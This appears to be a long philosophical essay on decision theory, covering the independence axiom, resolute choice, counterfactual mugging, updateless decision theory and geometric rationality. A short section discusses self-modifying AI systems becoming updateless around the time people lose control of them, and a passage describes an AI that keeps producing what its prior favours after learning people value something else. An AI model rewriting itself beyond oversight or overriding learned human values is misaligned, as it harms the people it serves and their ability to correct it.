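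The reply is weaker against the charge that the agent acts against its preference. If Machina's rule correctly describes what the agent prefers after the white ball, then taking S doesn't go against that preference. But Gustafsson can say that the rule misdescribes it, since S and R are the only lotteries still available and the agent's own index assigns 1 to S and 1.65 to R. The defender has to answer that the index ranks lotteries only as seen from the start of the tree. That answer is consistent, but it only restates the rejection of separability. Gustafsson's charge also assumes, without support, that a preference at the moment of choice can concern only what is still possible.

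### Reasons for carrying on

The defender's case would be stronger with an independent reason for an agent holding a white ball to care about the orange ones. Gauthier suggests that following the plan is better than what the agent could have expected if it had never adopted one. In the Allais tree, the agent gets a sure million instead of lottery B. Gustafsson, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, replies that this is the wrong comparison by the time the agent has to act. The comparison was a good reason to adopt the plan, but after the draw the alternative to S is R, not B.

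Gustafsson also compares attachment to a plan with honouring sunk costs. He argues that having adopted a plan gives the agent no reason to continue with it, whatever its reasons for adopting it were. He directs this argument at agents who count keeping to a plan as part of the outcome. It also seems fairly strong against Machina's agent, whose choice depends on a prize it can no longer win.

In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson describe a case where there seems to be a reason to carry on with the plan. An official can give some good to one person outright, or toss a coin to decide which of two others gets it. Tossing the coin wastes a little of the good, but she prefers it because it gives two people a fair chance. Once the coin has landed, giving the good to the first person would waste nothing. But Bradley and Stefánsson argue that this would take back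 a benefit she has already given, because having had a fair chance is worth something even to the person who loses. The official therefore still has a reason to follow through after the toss. They treat this as an instance of Rabinowicz's wise choice.

They don't extend the argument to every violation of independence-like conditions. When an agent simply dislikes betting on unknown odds, they find no lasting benefit in sticking to the plan and think it would mean ignoring what the agent has since learned. An agent at Raiffa's urn that cares only about prizes seems more like this bettor than like the official, because taking R would not deprive anyone of something the plan had given them.

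### Whether the later self would cooperate

Even if carrying out the plan is reasonable, the agent has to be able to do it. Jaffray treats this as a problem of cooperation among the agent's selves at different times. He doubts Karni and Safra's assumption that these selves behave like players in a game, each looking after its own interests, because parts of one mind can't bluff or hide their intentions from each other. He still thinks the selves need some shared goal, because it isn't obvious that a later self should care about events that can no longer happen.

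He proposes that the agent aim to avoid dominated plans. He designed the procedure for agents with imprecise probabilities, but one can also apply it to the Allais tree. The agent first discards every dominated plan. Then, from the last choice point back to the first, the self at each point vetoes any plan that falls short of the best it could do from there by more than a fixed amount. The agent adopts the best plan that survives.

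For the risk-weighted agent, taking S after the white ball means giving up 0.653, the difference in value between R and S when each is considered on its own. If the agent's later self won't give up that much, it vetoes the plan "take S", and the agent ends up with lottery B.

The procedure still protects the agent from Gustafsson's pump. Paying the dealer to go away yields a million minus the fee, which is worse in every case than refusing both offers and keeping the million. The agent therefore discards that plan at the outset, refuses to pay, and later takes R. It avoids the sure loss, though it doesn't get its favourite plan. Giving up separability only this far is enough to escape the pump, so full resolve isn't needed. The drawback is that the agent accepts lottery B, worth 0.9901, when paying the fee would have left it with 0.995.

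### Choices the agent would have made

Machina's rule is clear when the agent makes no choices in the other parts of the tree. When the agent does make choices there, applying the rule requires specifying what it would have chosen. In the coin example above, the agent would choose D over C directly, but it keeps C on heads because it would have taken A on tails, a choice it never had to make.

Wakker compares two ways of handling this. *Committed updating* starts from the best overall plan, holds the unreached part of it fixed, and ranks the remaining options on that basis. Wakker identifies this as the standard method and finds it suggested in Machina's paper. *Strategic updating*, his own proposal, pairs each option with whatever choice elsewhere would have suited it best.

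In his example, an event with a probability of one half determines which of two menus the agent faces. Call the event heads. The agent ranks lotteries by a rank-dependent rule that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to people's choices, with these values for each plan:

| Choice on heads | With an even chance of $100 on tails | With a sure $40 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of $112 | 26.0 | 25.6 |
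| Even chance of $100 | 24.2 | 23.9 |
| Sure $40 | 23.9 | 25.7 |

The best plan is to gamble whichever way the coin lands, for $112 on heads and $100 on tails. Wakker removes the $112 gamble to find out how the agent ranks the other two options on heads. Committed updating holds fixed that the agent would have gambled on tails, so it ranks the $100 gamble (24.2) above the sure $40 (23.9). But a resolute agent that knew from the start that there was no $112 gamble would have planned to take the sure $40 whichever way the coin landed (25.7). Strategic updating therefore ranks the sure $40 above the $100 gamble.

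Wakker objects that committed updating makes the value of one option depend on which others are on the menu. A different third option could have made the sure $40 part of the best plan on tails, and the $40 would then have ranked above the $100 gamble on heads. He proves that a resolute agent chooses the option with the highest strategically updated value, whatever the menu. His proposal therefore gives a more accurate account of the preferences behind resolute agents' choices without changing those choices.

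The account also makes some of those preferences look strange. Suppose an agent prefers an even chance of X or Y to getting either one for certain. A coin lands heads, and the agent can now choose X, Y or a second toss. Under strategic updating, it can choose X and still value its situation as an even chance of X or Y, because it would have chosen Y on tails. The same reasoning applies to choosing Y or tossing again, so the agent is indifferent between all three. Wakker acknowledges that readers may find these "vacuous promises" unsatisfactory, since the agent will never have to keep them. He thinks anyone who accepts resolute choice has to accept them, and says critics may read his paper as an argument against resolute choice.

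### Where the plan begins

An agent that follows a plan must remember something about its past, unlike one that judges each choice afresh. McClennen's resolute agent only needs to remember the instruction "take S if the ball is white", while an agent that follows Machina's rule must also remember the probabilities and prizes in the branches that didn't happen.

Either way, the agent needs to know which earlier time to plan from. Suppose that before the draw from the urn, the risk-weighted agent stood to win 5 million if a fair coin landed heads, and it landed tails. If the plan dates from just before the draw, the agent takes S. If it dates from before the toss, the plan with S is worth 1.25 and the plan with R is worth about 1.293, so the agent takes R. Even an earlier 6% chance of 5 million would have changed its choice. Two agents with the same ordering and the same options can therefore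 act differently because one of them earlier lost a gamble.

According to Wakker, Machina accepts that a complete analysis would include every risk in the agent's past, but suggests ignoring those from long ago if their effects have faded. Whether they have faded depends on the agent's index. For the risk-weighted agent in this example, the age of the losing ticket makes no difference.

The further back the plan begins, the less likely the agent was to reach its present choice. Kim Border and Uzi Segal showed that if the index is smooth and the rest of the plan stays fixed, the agent's preferences at that choice approach expected utility as the probability of reaching it shrinks to zero.

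Suppose the rest of the risk-weighted agent's plan gives it a chance a of at least 1 million and a chance b of at least 5 million. In a choice it was very unlikely to reach, it acts almost as if it were maximising expected utility, with utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for 1 million and 1 + b/a for 5 million. It takes R over S if b is more than a tenth of a. An agent that planned over its whole life might therefore look like an expected utility maximiser in each choice, with utilities that depend on the other risks it had faced.

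Wakker shows that this need not happen if the agent also had choices to make in the other branches. In his example, two plans tie for best, one including X and the other Z, so the agent ranks X and Z equally when it reaches the choice. It ranks an even mixture of X and Z, with a dollar added to every prize, below both because the mixture fits neither plan. An expected utility maximiser that was indifferent between X and Z would prefer this mixture. The difference remains however unlikely the agent was to reach the choice. Wakker also points out that new choices and chance events appear throughout the tree as time passes, which makes it less realistic to assume that the rest of the tree stays fixed.

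### Options and events outside the plan

A plan made at the start can't cover offers nobody foresaw. Machina's rule still gives an answer, because the agent can put the new option into the old tree and compare the results. Suppose, after the white ball, someone unexpectedly offers the risk-weighted agent a 97% chance of 5 million in place of S. An 11% chance of that gamble and an 89% chance of a million is worth about 1.005, which is more than lottery A, so the agent accepts the offer even though its plan didn't include it.

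Wakker thinks committed updating is the right method for such cases. If an agent had expected the $112 gamble and found it missing only on arrival, it would have gambled on tails, so it is reasonable to hold that choice fixed. He says the resulting preference comes from being misinformed and shows little about the agent's attitude to risk.

In *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, Hill (2013) asks which events a plan covers. He discusses agents who don't know the relevant probabilities. For example, an investor knows that a new drug has a one-third chance of a regular result, but not how the remaining probability divides between good and bad. She prefers betting on "regular" to betting on "good", but prefers "good or bad" to "regular or bad". In the usual argument against her, she learns whether the result is bad before she chooses. If it isn't, both choices are between "regular" and "good",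 so if she considers only what can still happen, she will abandon one of her plans.

Hill replies that this assumes she expects to learn exactly that. She might think the company could report nothing. She then has to plan for both cases, and she may prefer one bet if the company reports and another if it doesn't. Whichever bet she prefers at the start, she will still prefer it in one of these cases. Hill argues that dynamic consistency should apply only to the events the agent herself has in mind. He proves that agents can satisfy this version and keep separability without maximising expected utility.

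Suppose instead that she is certain she will learn exactly one of several exclusive events, and nothing else. Hill proves that if the agent is dynamically consistent, her beliefs must separate into beliefs about which event will occur and beliefs about what follows from each. Such beliefs don't produce the troublesome pattern of bets for that tree. Hill concludes that an agent with that pattern isn't thinking of the tree her critics have drawn.

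This is a good reply for the investor, but it does little for the risk-weighted agent. Hill's results concern unknown probabilities, while Raiffa tells his agent how many balls of each colour are in the urn and that it will see which one it has drawn. The agent is already considering exactly the events in the tree, and its preferences still conflict if it keeps separability. It can use only the more modest point that a plan doesn't bind the agent in situations the plan didn't cover.

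### What the agent keeps

Before anything has happened, the plan-following agent has no reason to change its ordering or its choice rule. In each tree, its rule leads to the best available lottery by its own ordering, so no other rule could lead to a better one, provided that nothing else in the tree depends on which rule it uses. It has the same preferences between lotteries as the naive agent and differs only in that it doesn't judge each choice afresh.

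The agent also has no reason to change later, as long as it keeps judging whole plans from the same starting point. After the white ball, it would turn down an offer to make it judge afresh, because accepting would turn lottery A into lottery B. But if the starting point moved to the present at every choice, Machina's rule would compare only what could still happen, and the agent would be naive again. A successor that inherited its ordering but used the white ball as its starting point would take R.

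## Choosing one policy before any observation

Critics of plan-following ask why an agent that has drawn a white ball should still care what an orange ball would have paid. This is hard to answer for Raiffa's urn, because nothing the agent does after drawing a white ball affects that payoff. Theorists of updateless choice begin with cases where the agent's choice does affect what it would have received had it observed something else.

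### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009). Omega is a perfectly honest being that can predict what anyone would do in any situation, including ones that never arise. Omega tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The agent knew nothing about this before the toss and will never meet Omega again, and paying has no other effect.

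An agent that *updates* on the toss gives heads a probability of zero from then on. Paying costs it $100 and refusing costs nothing, so it refuses. An updateless agent compares the two policies by its *prior*, the probabilities it had before it observed anything:

Pay on tails: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

Refuse on tails: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

The agent therefore pays. It knows the coin landed tails, but it uses that fact only to work out which part of its policy to carry out, not which policy is best.

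Decision theories differ on this case. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent refuses to pay under causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes, and under evidential decision theory, which counts anything the act is evidence for. It pays under updateless decision theory, because its decision affects the heads branch as well as the tails branch.

A commenter under Nesov's post gives a more everyday version. A lottery has two tickets left at $100 each, and one wins $10,000. A man is out when the sellers call, so his neighbour buys one for him. It loses, and the neighbour asks for his $100 back. Other commenters agreed that the man should pay, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when the neighbour bought it. But they also noticed that he has a friendship to protect and may want similar favours in future, which are reasons to pay that Omega's victim doesn't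 have.

Whether an updateless agent pays also depends on how it ranks lotteries. An agent that maximises expected money would pay any sum below $10,000. The cautious risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p², if its utility is linear in money, values the policy of paying $100 at 2,425, so it pays too, but it would refuse to pay more than about $3,333. A maximin agent never pays, because the worst result of paying is a loss and the worst result of refusing is no change.

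In a symmetric version of the problem, these differences disappear. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent whose policy is to pay either way gains $9,900 for certain, so even the maximin agent prefers this policy. An agent that considers only what can still happen refuses either way and gains nothing. So an expected utility maximiser that updates can also miss out on a sure gain, although it satisfies independence.

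### Why an agent would make itself pay

Before the toss, even an agent that updates would prefer to be one that pays. If it knew about the deal in advance, it could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing Omega's request. After tails, it would then lose less by paying than by refusing. An agent maximising expected money would pay up to $4,950 for such a contract. Nesov suggests the contract but then rules it out because Omega reveals the deal only after the toss.

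An agent that could rewrite itself could commit to paying without a contract or advance notice of this particular deal. If it thinks it may one day face a similar deal, then by its present probabilities it does better to become an agent that will pay. An expected utility maximiser that updates is therefore not reflectively stable when others respond to predictions of its behaviour. It is stable under the theorem about reflectively stable consequentialists only because the theorem's setups exclude such cases.

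Omega doesn't need to be a perfect predictor. Suppose its prediction is correct with probability q, whatever the agent's policy is. Paying then raises the expected prize by (2q − 1) × $5,000 and costs $50 on average, so paying is the better policy whenever q is above 50.5%.

The agent's beliefs about which predictors exist matter more. Another commenter under Nesov's post imagines a second being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent expects to meet exactly one of the two, it should commit to paying Omega only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33%.

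An agent also has no reason to rewrite itself to pay for a bet it already knows it has lost. Suppose it learns at eleven that the coin landed tails, and becomes able to rewrite itself at noon. By noon it assigns heads a probability of zero, so it gains nothing by making itself pay. If it rewrote itself then, it would keep its noon probabilities as its prior, and would be updateless only about what it had yet to learn. Updating is still unstable, because an agent that continues to update continues to have a reason to change.

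### Garrabrant's argument

In his comment of December 2022, Garrabrant went from the claim that reflectively stable agents are updateless to a conclusion about independence. The argument has three steps:

1. Every argument for expected utility that he knows of assumes or implies that when an agent makes an observation, it stops caring about the possibilities that the observation rules out.
2. Reflectively stable agents don't stop caring about those possibilities.
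3. These arguments therefore give a reflectively stable agent no reason to satisfy independence.

Garrabrant's example of the first step is Yudkowsky's switch. The agent pays to move the switch back after the toss because it now compares only the certain million with the gamble, ignoring the result that didn't occur. Garrabrant objects that people justify this later choice with reasoning they reject in counterfactual mugging, when Omega asks for money. He says that if they reject it there, they should be open to agents that never use it. He doesn't claim that the two problems are the same.

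*On The Independence Axiom* equates this kind of updating with judging each branch of a tree separately. Both the derivation of independence and Gustafsson's money pumps rely on this premise, called separability.

The first step is less convincing as a claim about every argument for expected utility. Marschak and Samuelson argued that the outcomes of a lottery can't complement each other, and their argument doesn't depend on the agent ever observing anything. It may be a bad argument, but pointing out that stable agents don't update is not enough to answer it.

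In an ordinary decision tree with no predictors, an expected utility maximiser loses nothing by updating, because its later choices always match its best plan. It has a reason to stop updating only if it might meet a predictor like Omega. An agent that violates independence can have a reason to stop even without a predictor, as the risk-weighted agent does in the Allais tree.

Garrabrant's alternative to expected utility lets an agent use any complete ordering of lotteries and adopt the policy whose lottery ranks highest. In the Allais tree, this gives the same choices as resolute choice. If there are predictors, the agent must also include their responses when it works out which lottery each policy leads to.

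Garrabrant hedges the proposal heavily. He doubts that anyone yet has a coherent theory, and he says that rational agents can have utility functions but don't have to. By "updateless" he means only that an agent doesn't discard possibilities when it makes observations, which leaves open what it does instead. He says he can confidently claim only that anyone persuaded by the style of argument used for independence should probably also be persuaded by the arguments for updating, and would then not be reflectively stable.

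### Two copies and three buttons

The suggestion that independence might fail for agents like this predates Garrabrant's comment. *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (Dai 2009) raises it for *indexical* uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where or when one is in the world. Wei Dai, who later formulated updateless decision theory, thinks independence makes sense when the uncertainty is about which possible world is actual. On his view, only one of those worlds is actual, so what happens in the others shouldn't affect what an agent wants in this one. But two locations in the same world are both actual, so this argument doesn't carry over to indexical uncertainty.

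In his example, someone copies a person in her sleep, and the original and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. Neither knows which one she is, and each wants at least one of them to receive a vaccine that works. Because they are in the same position, they will press the same button. They should press C, so that one of them gets each vaccine.

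Now suppose each describes the outcomes as "I get A" and "I get B", and let p be her probability of being the original. Pressing C gives her A with probability p and otherwise B. She prefers this to getting B for certain, so by independence she must prefer A to B. But she also prefers it to getting A for certain, so she must prefer B to A.

She can remove the contradiction by describing outcomes for both people together, as "we both get A" or "we get one of each". But then the probability of being the original doesn't affect her decision. Dai concluded that it was unclear what people were disagreeing about when they argued over such probabilities.

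Nesov replied under Dai's post that the problem extends beyond copies. Possible worlds can trade with each other, he said, so independence is only an approximation even for ordinary uncertainty. He imagined a coin toss that determines which of two agents will exist. Each could produce one unit of what it wants or three units of what the other wants. Under the prior, serving themselves gives each an expected half a unit, while serving each other gives each one and a half. A commenter objected that this was just a prisoner's dilemma spread across two worlds, and that Nesov hadn't explained how the agents would come to cooperate. Nesov's answer requires that each agent can tell whether the other would keep to the deal, as Omega can in counterfactual mugging.

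Nesov proposed choosing between whole strategies, rather than individual actions, by "expected utility (or some other order to that effect)". The alternative in brackets anticipates Garrabrant's proposal by 13 years, but Nesov doesn't develop it.

Dai recalls, in a comment under *On The Independence Axiom*, that he wrote up updateless decision theory two months later, drawing on this discussion. The write-up still used expected utility to handle uncertainty about mathematics, such as what a given program will output. In a note, he asked readers to treat this as a placeholder until someone solved the problem of handling such uncertainty, which he says is still open as far as he knows. So Dai did not think he had shown that updateless agents must maximise expected utility. But the note was about mathematical uncertainty, and doesn't imply that he had rejected expected utility for ordinary lotteries.

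### From updatelessness to independence

An agent can choose without updating and still satisfy independence. The agent that valued the policy of paying Omega at $4,950 used its prior to evaluate policies rather than acts, but it was maximising expected money, so its preferences between lotteries satisfied independence throughout. Updateless decision theory usually takes this form.

The agent can appear to violate independence. Once the coin has landed tails, keeping $100 is better than giving it away, but when each option comes with the heads branch, the agent prefers to give it away. Independence, though, only compares mixtures that have the same third lottery. Here heads brings $10,000 in one mixture and nothing in the other. Suppose instead that Omega paid on heads whatever the agent would have done on tails:

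| Omega's payment on heads | Policy | Tails | Heads | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only if the agent would pay on tails | Pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Only if the agent would pay on tails | Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Whatever the agent would do on tails | Pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Whatever the agent would do on tails | Refuse | $0 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

When the heads branch is fixed, the agent keeps its $100, as independence requires.

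A commenter under Dai's post describes another apparent violation. An agent enters a room twice, forgetting the first visit before the second, and presses one of two buttons each time. Button X pays $100 with probability p. Button Y pays $150 with probability p, but it can pay only once. The agent can't tell the two visits apart, so unless it randomises, it presses the same button both times. If p is 0.5, pressing Y twice has an expected value of $112.50 and pressing X twice has one of $100, so the agent should press Y. If p is 0.8, the values are $144 for Y and $160 for X, so it should press X.

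There is no violation of independence once the agent works out the lottery that each policy leads to. Independence seems to require pressing Y for every p because $150 is always better than $100, but Y does not offer $150 with probability p at each press, since the prize may already be gone by the second. There is no violation in the vaccine case either, because pressing C maximises the probability that at least one person receives a vaccine that works.

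In the Allais tree, by contrast, nobody predicts the agent's choice, and the fixed prize is the same whatever the agent would do after drawing a white ball. An updateless expected utility maximiser with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 takes R whether the fixed prize is a million or nothing. An updateless risk-weighted agent takes S if the fixed prize is a million and R if it is nothing. Neither agent has a reason before the draw to change how it chooses. Only the risk-weighted agent violates independence, and it does so because of how it ranks lotteries.

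An updateless agent can therefore violate independence, but it doesn't have to. *On The Independence Axiom* suggests that the most reflectively stable agents may be the ones that violate the axiom. Garrabrant's argument doesn't support this, because an updateless expected utility maximiser is just as stable in these examples.

A defender of independence could also try to repair separability by having the agent ignore a possibility that an observation has ruled out, unless what happens in that possibility depends on what the agent would do after the observation. This agent pays Omega on tails, because Omega's payment on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. At Raiffa's urn, it ignores the orange balls. In the derivation of independence, Z never depends on the choice between X and Y, so this weaker principle, together with dynamic consistency and reduction, is still enough to derive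 the axiom.

The repair allows for counterfactual mugging, but the principle now needs a new justification. The usual reason for ignoring the orange balls is that drawing one is no longer possible. An agent that pays Omega can't use that reason, because it pays even though heads is no longer possible. It can only argue that its choice doesn't affect what an orange ball would pay. The risk-weighted agent already accepts this. It takes S because adding an overall 1% chance of nothing is worse when there is an 89% chance of a million, and it cares about that overall chance whether or not it can affect the 89%. Requiring it to ignore the 89% amounts to requiring independence.

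Garrabrant's argument therefore removes one of the main supports for the independence axiom but doesn't give a reason to violate it. Buchak's claim that agents can reasonably care about the overall spread of outcomes would be such a reason, and an updateless agent could accept or reject that claim.

### Self-modifying AI systems and exploitation

Garrabrant doesn't expect machine learning to produce updateless systems, at least probably not by the time people lose control of them. But he thinks systems that can inspect and easily modify themselves might quickly become reflectively stable, and so updateless. He accepts that they might not, but he thinks the arguments that they would develop a utility function can equally be used to argue that they would become updateless, and so might never develop one.

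Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the usual argument for expecting AI systems to maximise expected utility. The argument is that systems at least as capable as humans would not be open to money pumps, so they would behave as if they were maximising it. Bales mentions Garrabrant's objection in a footnote, but his own objections don't depend on it. He accepts that exploitability arguments exist for independence but says nobody has provided one for continuity.

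He also doubts that pressure to make AI systems more capable would make them immune to exploitation. Immunity is useful only if someone knows the system's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the means. In practice, people usually take advantage of each other through lies, threats or economic power, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against these. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet they survive in competitive markets.

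Immunity also requires computation, and it takes development effort that could have gone into something more useful, such as a better understanding of financial markets. A system that designs its own successor may also have a reason not to give it transitive preferences. Bales considers a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these. Suppose it prefers A to C instead. It would then pay to get A rather than C, which the original system would consider a waste.

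Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation may push AI systems towards behaving more like expected utility maximisers, especially where someone is likely to exploit them. He finds it unclear whether they would modify themselves to avoid exploitation.

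## Whether independence binds a policy that is chosen once

An updateless agent uses its prior to choose one policy and afterwards only carries it out. Separability concerns how an agent should choose at a later point, so it does not apply to an agent that makes no later choices. Independence is also harder to defend for such an agent, because the axiom relates a preference in one problem to a preference in another, and an agent that chooses only once may never express the second preference.

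### A decision with no other to agree with

Nesov argued in reply to Garrabrant that decisions can be coherent with each other only if the agent makes them in several situations. An updateless agent makes a single decision in one situation, so there is no other decision for it to be coherent with.

Suppose such an agent is sure that it faces the Allais tree with a million as the fixed prize, and it adopts the policy of taking S. To accuse it of violating independence, one must add that it would have taken R if the fixed prize had been nothing, but it never chooses from that menu. On Nesov's account, demanding coherence amounts to asking what the agent would do if someone withdrew most of its policies after its preferences had settled and just before it chose. The agent would then have to update on which policies were left, but nobody actually withdraws any.

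He applied this to updateless decision theory, which usually assumes expected utility. He thinks agents have a reason to maximise expected utility because they act in many situations and their actions should fit together. An agent that becomes updateless may keep its utility function, but it loses this reason for having one. Garrabrant agreed that this makes it odd to describe updateless agents as expected utility maximisers.

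Nesov did not conclude that independence is a mistake, and he called expected utility "no more a mistake than updatelessness". He thinks every decision theory needs some principle of coherence, though he can't say exactly what kind, and he considers the lack of one a flaw in pure updatelessness.

### What a single choice can show

*Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) asks when a finite list of choices between pairs of lotteries fits expected utility. No utility function fits both a choice of A over B and a choice of D over C, but the paper points out that someone who makes both choices has not directly broken the independence axiom. The axiom links a choice between two lotteries to a choice between mixtures of those two, and C and D are not such mixtures of A and B. The axiom connects the two choices through S and R, which the person was never asked to compare.

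A test Fishburn published in 1975 shows why. For each choice, the test subtracts the probabilities in the rejected lottery from those in the chosen one. Expected utility can represent all the choices as strict preferences exactly when no weighted average of these differences is zero.

| Choice | Nothing | 1 million | 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −0.01 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| D over C | +0.01 | −0.11 | +0.10 |

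The two rows average to zero, so the pair fails. One choice between two different lotteries can't fail, because no second row cancels its difference. For example, choosing A over B fits utilities of 0, 1 and 1.05, and choosing D over C fits 0, 1 and 2.

To catch a violation, an experimenter therefore has to pose problems that are related in the right way. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if the prizes are drawn at random from a continuous range, any answers will fit expected utility with probability one. They checked data that researchers had gathered by a similar method and found that, of 4,741 people who had answered at least two questions, none had faced questions on which a violation of expected utility alone was possible. However, 2,035 had faced questions on which their answers could contradict expected utility together with a preference for more money, and 414 gave such answers.

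### The utility function behind a policy

An agent usually chooses among more than two policies. If it can randomise between them, any mixture of two reachable lotteries is also reachable, so the reachable lotteries form a convex set.

Suppose the agent chooses a lottery on the boundary of this set. By the *supporting hyperplane theorem*, some flat surface touches the set at that point and has the whole set on one side. The vector perpendicular to the surface gives the utilities of the outcomes, as in the theorem about reflectively stable successors. Under these utilities, the chosen lottery has at least as much expected utility as any other lottery the agent could have chosen.

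An agent that prefers more money will choose a lottery on the boundary, because from any lottery in the interior it could move a little probability from "nothing" to "5 million". The formula for the utilities of the risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p², which we applied to choices it was very unlikely to reach, also works here. It gives utilities of 0, 1 and 1 if the agent chose A, and 0, 1 and 2 if it chose D.

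This result extends to all the situations that one policy covers. Suppose the agent will have to choose between A and B with probability w, and otherwise between C and D. A policy's expected utility is the weighted average of its expected utilities in the two problems. If a policy maximizes expected utility for some utility function, then its choice in each problem also maximizes expected utility for that function. One utility function therefore fits all the policy's choices in situations that have a positive probability. The argument assumes that the agent's choice in one situation doesn't affect the other situations, so it fails when Omega predicts the agent's choices.

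The risk-weighted agent therefore never adopts a policy of taking A in one problem and D in the other. That policy gives the same overall lottery as choosing at random between "A and C" and "B and D", and this agent dislikes mixing. When the two problems are equally likely, "A and C" is worth 0.3080, "B and D" 0.3070 and "A and D" only 0.3050. The agent adopts "A and C" if w is above about 44% and "B and D" if it is below.

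So an agent that plans for both problems at once does not show the Allais pattern. The pattern appears only when we compare an agent that is sure of facing the first problem with an agent that has the same ordering but is sure of facing the second.

### When an agent prefers a mixture

An agent that likes mixtures could adopt "A and D". The only utilities that fit this policy are 0, 1 and 1.1. They make the agent indifferent between A and B and between C and D, so they allow its choices but don't explain them.

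No utility function can account for a strict preference for a mixture over both of its components. An even mixture of X and Y has an expected utility halfway between theirs, so it can't be higher than both, and it equals the higher one only if all three are equal. Suppose the mother in Machina's example pays a small fee to toss a coin rather than give the treat to either child outright. Then even a single choice among these three options conflicts with expected utility, unless she values paying the fee itself.

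A rule other than expected utility maximisation can still pick policies that maximise expected utility. *Geometric UDT* describes an AI system that gives even odds to two hypotheses, that people value puppies and that they value rainbows, and will later learn which is true. Under the puppy hypothesis, making puppies is worth 90 in each of the two possible worlds, including the one where people value rainbows. Under the rainbow hypothesis, making rainbows is worth 100 in each world. Always making rainbows has an expected utility of 100, compared with 95 for making whatever people turn out to value. An updateless expected utility maximiser would therefore make rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

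The essay proposes treating the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. The system picks the policy with the highest product of gains, measured from what each hypothesis would get if the system updated. In this example, no policy improves on updating for both parties, so the system makes what people value. That policy maximises expected utility if the prior on the puppy hypothesis is 10/19 instead of the system's honest prior of one half, but every other policy then ties with it. The system chose the policy by a different rule, so the fit shows only that the policy can be described as maximising expected utility.

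### Fairness between possible worlds

Garrabrant's own alternative to expected utility, *geometric rationality*, does give an agent strict preferences for mixtures. The agent has several utility functions U₁, U₂ and so on, each scaled between 0 and 1, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that sum to 1. To value a lottery L, it works out L's expected utility on each function and takes the weighted geometric mean:

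V(L) = (expected U₁)^w₁ × (expected U₂)^w₂ × …

With one utility function, this is expected utility. When there are several, an extra tenth of a point matters more on a function with a low score, so the agent tries not to neglect any of them.

His example is a married couple, treated as a single agent. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston, and Bob's preference is stronger, so between these two they would choose Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of getting a job in California. He would like living there much more than in either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They plan to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the following ones, weighted equally, produce these preferences.

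| Lottery | Bob | Alice | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.346 |
| Boston | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.424 |
| California | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.548 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.550 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.525 |

Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses the couple's preference between the two cities, which violates independence. They rate the mixture of California and Atlanta slightly above a guaranteed move to California. Bob already does so well in the worlds where he gets the job that they think Alice should have her way in the others. If he doesn't get it, they won't pay a penny to switch to Boston, because they still take the California worlds into account. Garrabrant thinks one person can reasonably treat their own different kinds of preference the way the couple treats Alice's and Bob's.

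One commenter on Garrabrant's post objected that Bob could promise to compensate Alice, and both would be better off than under the couple's plan. Garrabrant replied that he was assuming compensation wasn't possible, which is why he had picked such a large decision. Another commenter suggested including the job offer in the outcomes, so that "Atlanta after a rejection" can have a higher utility than "Boston after a rejection". This change fits the choice in the example. But with the utilities above, the couple would choose Boston after a rejection if the chance of the job had been below 25%, and Atlanta if it had been above. So the outcome would have to include the odds Bob once had, as well as the fact that he didn't get the job.

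Wei Dai had earlier described a case with more at stake. One AI system wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants at least 60% turned into staples. If they merge into a system that maximises the sum of their utilities, it will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, so the system with the less likely goal will refuse to merge. Both might accept a merged system that gave each goal an even chance, but that system would violate independence, because it would prefer a coin toss between the goals to pursuing either one outright. A commenter pointed out that they could toss a trusted coin first and then build an ordinary expected utility maximiser for the winner. This seems to solve the problem, because only the original agreement then violates independence and the agent they build doesn't need to.

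### Choosing a formula before knowing the options

In 2012, ten years before Nesov's exchange with Garrabrant, Benja Fallenstein raised a similar worry and defended independence against it. The worry was that someone deciding how to save the world won't face a series of comparable problems, so it isn't obvious why it matters what they would do with different options. A perfect reasoner could make a giant lookup table of what to do in every conceivable situation, and would then face only one choice, which table to use.

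Fallenstein answers that people need general principles because they can't foresee exactly which options they will have. For example, someone with a genie that can survey every possible table must give it a formula for picking the best table from whatever set turns out to be available. Since the formula has to work for many different sets, one can ask whether its choices are coherent even though the genie will use it only once. Fallenstein argues that a formula which steers the future in a consistent direction must satisfy independence.

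Fallenstein supports this last step by analogy with evidence. If one result of an experiment would make a hypothesis more likely, the other result must make it less likely. Otherwise, one should already have found the hypothesis more likely before doing the experiment. Fallenstein thinks the attractiveness of an action should work the same way. Suppose Omega offers a bet on a fair coin that pays $10,000 for correctly guessing heads and $100 for correctly guessing tails, with a 3% chance that Omega will be called away and cancel the game. If Omega stays, heads is the better bet, and if it leaves, the bet makes no difference. So one should bet on heads even without knowing whether Omega will stay.

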